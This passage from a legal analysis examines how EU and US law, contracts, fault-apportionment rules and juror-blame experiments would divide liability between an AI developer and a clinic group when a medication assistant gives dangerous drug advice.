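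A developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. However, Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any company that supplies its model. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The clinic group could ask for the scores as part of that agreement.

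Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Responsibility under the two articles therefore depends mainly on control, although Article 26 also expects the deployer to have some expertise.

Neither article imposes these duties yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules may change before then. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on how to divide responsibilities and what counts as a substantial modification.

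The Omnibus connects control with detection more closely in a new ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Providers of systems that foreseeably produce such material must have reasonable safeguards, which can include content classifiers and abuse detection. Providers that keep effective control of a system, such as through a web interface, must do more than those that release a model openly. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, and is not responsible for safeguards the provider should have installed.

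A similar rule for medical advice would require the clinic developer to act on its detector's results. But it would be too lenient towards the clinic group, because the ban deals with deployers who misuse a system on purpose, whereas a clinic owes its patients a duty of care even when it means well.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The AI Act regulates companies but does not compensate an injured patient. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets her claim compensation without proving carelessness, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so older rules still cover an assistant that launched in November.

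A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that is still within the manufacturer's control. The clinic developer hosts the model, so it could not argue that its responsibility ended when the clinic group signed up.

Another defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. A developer whose own detector had been finding dangerous answers for months would struggle to argue this. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The patient could use such an order to obtain the stored flags.

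The developer's best reply is that the Directive does not count information as a product, and a sentence about ibuprofen is information. The patient should therefore argue, as in *Garcia*, that the defect was the system's failure to block dangerous answers. If she succeeds, the clinic group could be liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. Neither could reduce what it owes her by blaming the other, and the clinic group's medical expertise would not release the developer from liability.

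### Bills in the US Congress

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would place most responsibility on developers. They would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable in the same way only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the deployer asked, as long as the developer was a party and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be held liable in its place and could then try to recover the money.

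This would work badly in the clinic case. The developer supplies health businesses, so a court could infer that it intended customers to use the model for medical advice. The clinic group would then have neither modified nor misused the system, and could be dismissed from the case even though it chose to send patients unreviewed answers. The patient might still sue the group under state law, which the bill would override only where they conflict.

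Detection would matter mainly to her warning claim. She would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product "left the developer's control". That phrase is easy to apply to a downloaded model but not to a hosted one, which arguably never leaves the developer's control.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, relies on the professional user's expertise instead. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors their tools make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and tell professionals about its known limitations and failures. A developer whose detector revealed a pattern of errors would need to disclose it to keep this protection. The Act would suit the hospital whose doctors check each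 draft, but it should not protect the medication assistant's developer.

Newer proposals focus on AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by Hawley to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill on hacking by agents. Dividing liability by each party's own conduct is fairer than dismissing the deployer. But recklessness is a demanding standard, and the bill would not cover a wrong answer about ibuprofen. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

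None of these proposals is law. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could displace California's rules.

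### California's AB 316 and SB 243

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't determine which defendant is responsible. The developer and the clinic group could still dispute causation and foreseeability, and each could still blame the other.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Anyone who makes such a chatbot available in California must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish the protocol, and an injured user can sue for breaches of the statute.

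An operator cannot follow such a protocol without recognising suicidal thoughts, so SB 243 in effect requires detection. It places this duty on the company that offers the chatbot, even if another company built the model. A small operator could buy detection from its developer but would still be responsible for the protocol. The clinic's assistant probably falls outside the statute because it answers questions about medicines and does not offer companionship.

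| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What mainly decides who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 25 and 26 | Duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | Control, with some expertise expected of deployers |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products supplied after 9 December 2026 | Control; detection ability weakens one defence |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Control over the design, and whether the deployer changed or misused it |
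| RISE Act | Bill | The user's professional expertise |
| California AB 316 | In force | None of the three; it removes a defence |
| California SB 243 | In force | Control of the chatbot service, with a duty that requires detection |

### What a contract can change

The developer and the clinic group can agree in advance who will bear the cost of an injury. Gabison and Xian favour this approach, citing the Coase theorem, an economic argument that parties who can bargain easily will find an efficient way to share a risk. But they add that legislators and courts must first clarify each party's rights, because otherwise the companies don't know what they are bargaining over.

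The usual tool is an indemnity. Suppose the clinic group has promised to cover all the developer's losses from patients' claims, and a court orders the developer to pay the patient $27,500. The developer must pay her and can then recover the money from the clinic group. The patient never agreed to the indemnity, so it does not limit her claim. Safeway's indemnity likewise did not remove PDX from the *Hardin* case.

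An indemnity protects the developer only as far as the company that gives it can pay. A group of 30 clinics might have the money to cover one stomach bleed but not a hundred. A full indemnity also gives the developer less reason to act on its flags. The clinic group should therefore refuse to cover injuries from answers that the developer's detector had flagged, unless the developer sent the group those flags in time.

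A usage policy sets conditions on what customers may do with the model. For example, the developer's policy might require a pharmacist to read all drug advice before patients see it. If the clinic group ignored this condition, the developer would have a claim for breach of contract and good evidence that the group was careless. The policy would help the developer less if the assistant's standing instructions, which reach the developer's servers with each question, showed that the model was writing directly to patients.

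The clinic group might also ask patients to waive their right to sue. Courts are often reluctant to enforce such waivers in medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce one that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. The EU Directive bars companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract.

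A contract is most useful for preventing injuries. A buyer of AI services should make sure that it specifies:

- which scores and flags the developer will send, how quickly, and how often flags at each score are right
- who may change a threshold or switch a filter off, and who must approve the change
- how much notice the developer will give before an update, and what it will test first
- whom each company will contact about an urgent danger, including at night
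- which records each company will keep, and for how long.

### How courts divide the damages

Most US states use comparative fault, under which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault and the patient's percentage reduces her compensation. Suppose her injury cost $50,000. The jury assigns 55 per cent of the fault to the developer, 35 per cent to the clinic group, and 10 per cent to the patient because the leaflet in her warfarin box had warned against ibuprofen. She is entitled to $45,000.

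If the state uses several liability, each company pays only its own share, which is $27,500 for the developer and $17,500 for the clinic group. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $45,000 from either company, which can then usually recover the other's share. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, such as 51 per cent. A few still follow contributory negligence, which bars her claim if she was at fault at all.

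| Rule | Both companies can pay | Only the clinic group can pay | Only the developer can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $45,000 | $17,500 | $27,500 |
| Joint and several liability | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% fault | $45,000 | $17,500 | $45,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The choice between several liability and joint and several liability matters most to the patient when one company is insolvent or based abroad. If both can pay, she receives the same amount under either rule, and the companies can argue over the split. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering.

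When one party can't pay its share of the damages, some courts reallocate that share to the other parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a case in which an insolvent party bore half the fault and two others bore 10 and 40 per cent. The court kept the same ratio and raised their shares to 20 and 80 per cent.

### How jurors move blame

Comparative fault relies on jurors to assign each party a percentage of the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a November 2026 experiment with 199 US adults, tested what happens when jurors want to blame the AI itself. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

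Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. Finally, participants learned how their percentages would affect the compensation, and divided the fault again.

About 36 per cent of the participants blamed the AI in at least one accident, giving 97 responses that assigned it a share of the blame. In 71 of these (73 per cent), the victim's share, the user's share or both rose noticeably once the AI was no longer an option. Removing one party leaves more blame for the others, which explains some of the increase. After the researchers allowed for this, blame still moved disproportionately to the victim or user in 26 of 95 responses (27 per cent).

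One participant initially gave the victim 10 per cent of the blame, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the participant gave the victim 25 per cent, the deployer 30 and the user 45. The deployer got less blame the second time, even though it had supplied the AI.

The clinic's patient is particularly exposed to this risk because she is both the victim and the user, so any blame that moves to either role would reduce her compensation. In the weight-loss case, participants gave the victim an average of 64 per cent of the fault after the AI was removed. But that victim had ignored advice to see a doctor, whereas the clinic's patient asked a sensible question and followed the answer. The researchers had also designed the weight-loss case so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm.

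The experiment treated the developer and deployer as one company, so it cannot show how jurors would divide blame between them. Participants judged whether each party had caused the harm, and whether it was obliged and able to prevent it. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more obligation and ability to prevent it received at least as much blame in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if the shares of blame were randomly reassigned. This suggests that a stored flag would tend to increase the developer's share, because it helps show that the developer was able to prevent the injury.

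The researchers also checked whether jurors who knew the financial consequences would manipulate their percentages to help the victim. They rarely did. Of 258 responses, 10 crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that did not learn about the threshold. The paper therefore recommends joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would protect a victim if blame moved to a user who could not pay, but not the clinic's patient if blame moved to her.

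Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked about 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. The difference was smaller in the cancer case. Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist for missing the bleed if they were told that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong.

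The clinic group could therefore expect a jury to treat it more harshly if it ignored a flag it received. It should also be allowed to tell the jury how often the flags were wrong, particularly since only about 3.5 per cent are right in the clinic example. These experiments concerned a radiologist who could see the AI's finding, not a company that kept the finding to itself.

Judges can reduce the risk of misplaced blame by telling jurors from the start that the AI cannot bear any fault. They can also have jurors assign percentages of fault only after deciding what each company could have prevented.

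### Four versions of the clinic case

To divide the duty in a particular case, a judge or lawyer can work through four questions:

1. Who could have recognised the danger in this answer, using the information they had or should have had?
2. Who could have stopped or corrected the answer before the patient acted on it?
3. Did either company remove a protection, or lead the other to rely on one?
4. How far did each company fall short of reasonable care, and how much did that contribute to the injury?

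The table applies them to four versions of the clinic case. The percentages are illustrative starting points that assume the patient was not at fault, and no court has set them.

| Version | Developer | Clinic group | Fact that would most change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer never sent the flag | 60% | 40% | The answer was dangerous only because of her ulcer |
| The clinic group received the flag and ignored it | 25% | 75% | The developer sent the score without explaining it |
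| The clinic group switched the filter off | 30% | 70% | The clinic group had falsely promised that pharmacists would read every answer |
| The clinic group downloaded the model | 0% | 100% | The developer had hidden a known problem with drug combinations |

**In the original example, the developer never sent the flag.** The developer should have the duty to act on the score, because it supplied the model and only its system had the score. The clinic group should keep the duty to make its service reasonably safe. It neglected that duty by sending patients advice that nobody had checked. If the answer had been dangerous only because of the patient's ulcer, the clinic group should bear nearly all the responsibility, because only it held the medical record.

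**The clinic group received the flag and ignored it.** Suppose the developer sent the score of 0.92 with the answer and had explained how often flags at each score were right, but the clinic group's software discarded the score. The clinic group should then bear the main duty to respond, because it had a specific warning, medical expertise and the patient's record, and its software could have held the answer for a pharmacist. The developer keeps a smaller share because it could have blocked the highest-scoring answers itself. If the developer had sent the score without documenting what it meant, the clinic group could not have used it, and the duty should be divided much as in the original example.

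**The clinic group switched the filter off.** Suppose the developer's filter blocked answers that scored 0.90 or more, and the clinic group disabled it because patients complained about refusals. The filter would have stopped this answer, so the clinic group should bear the main duty to replace it, for instance by having pharmacists review answers. The developer should still have explained the risk before allowing the change, and reconsidered the change if dangerous answers kept reaching patients. If the clinic group had falsely assured the developer that pharmacists would read every answer, and the developer had no reason to doubt this, the developer's share of the duty should fall close to zero.

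The U.S. Senate bill could produce a very different result. It defines a substantial modification as a change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The clinic group turned the protection off with a switch that the developer provided, which would probably not qualify, so the group might escape liability.

**If the clinic group downloaded the model,** it should bear the duty to monitor answers because nobody else can see or stop them. The developer's duty covers testing and documentation before release. The table applies only if the developer did both properly and the model was not defective for its intended use. If the developer knew that the model often approved dangerous drug combinations and left this out of the documentation, it should bear a substantial share of the responsibility, perhaps half or more if the clinic group reasonably relied on that documentation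 when deciding which checks to install.
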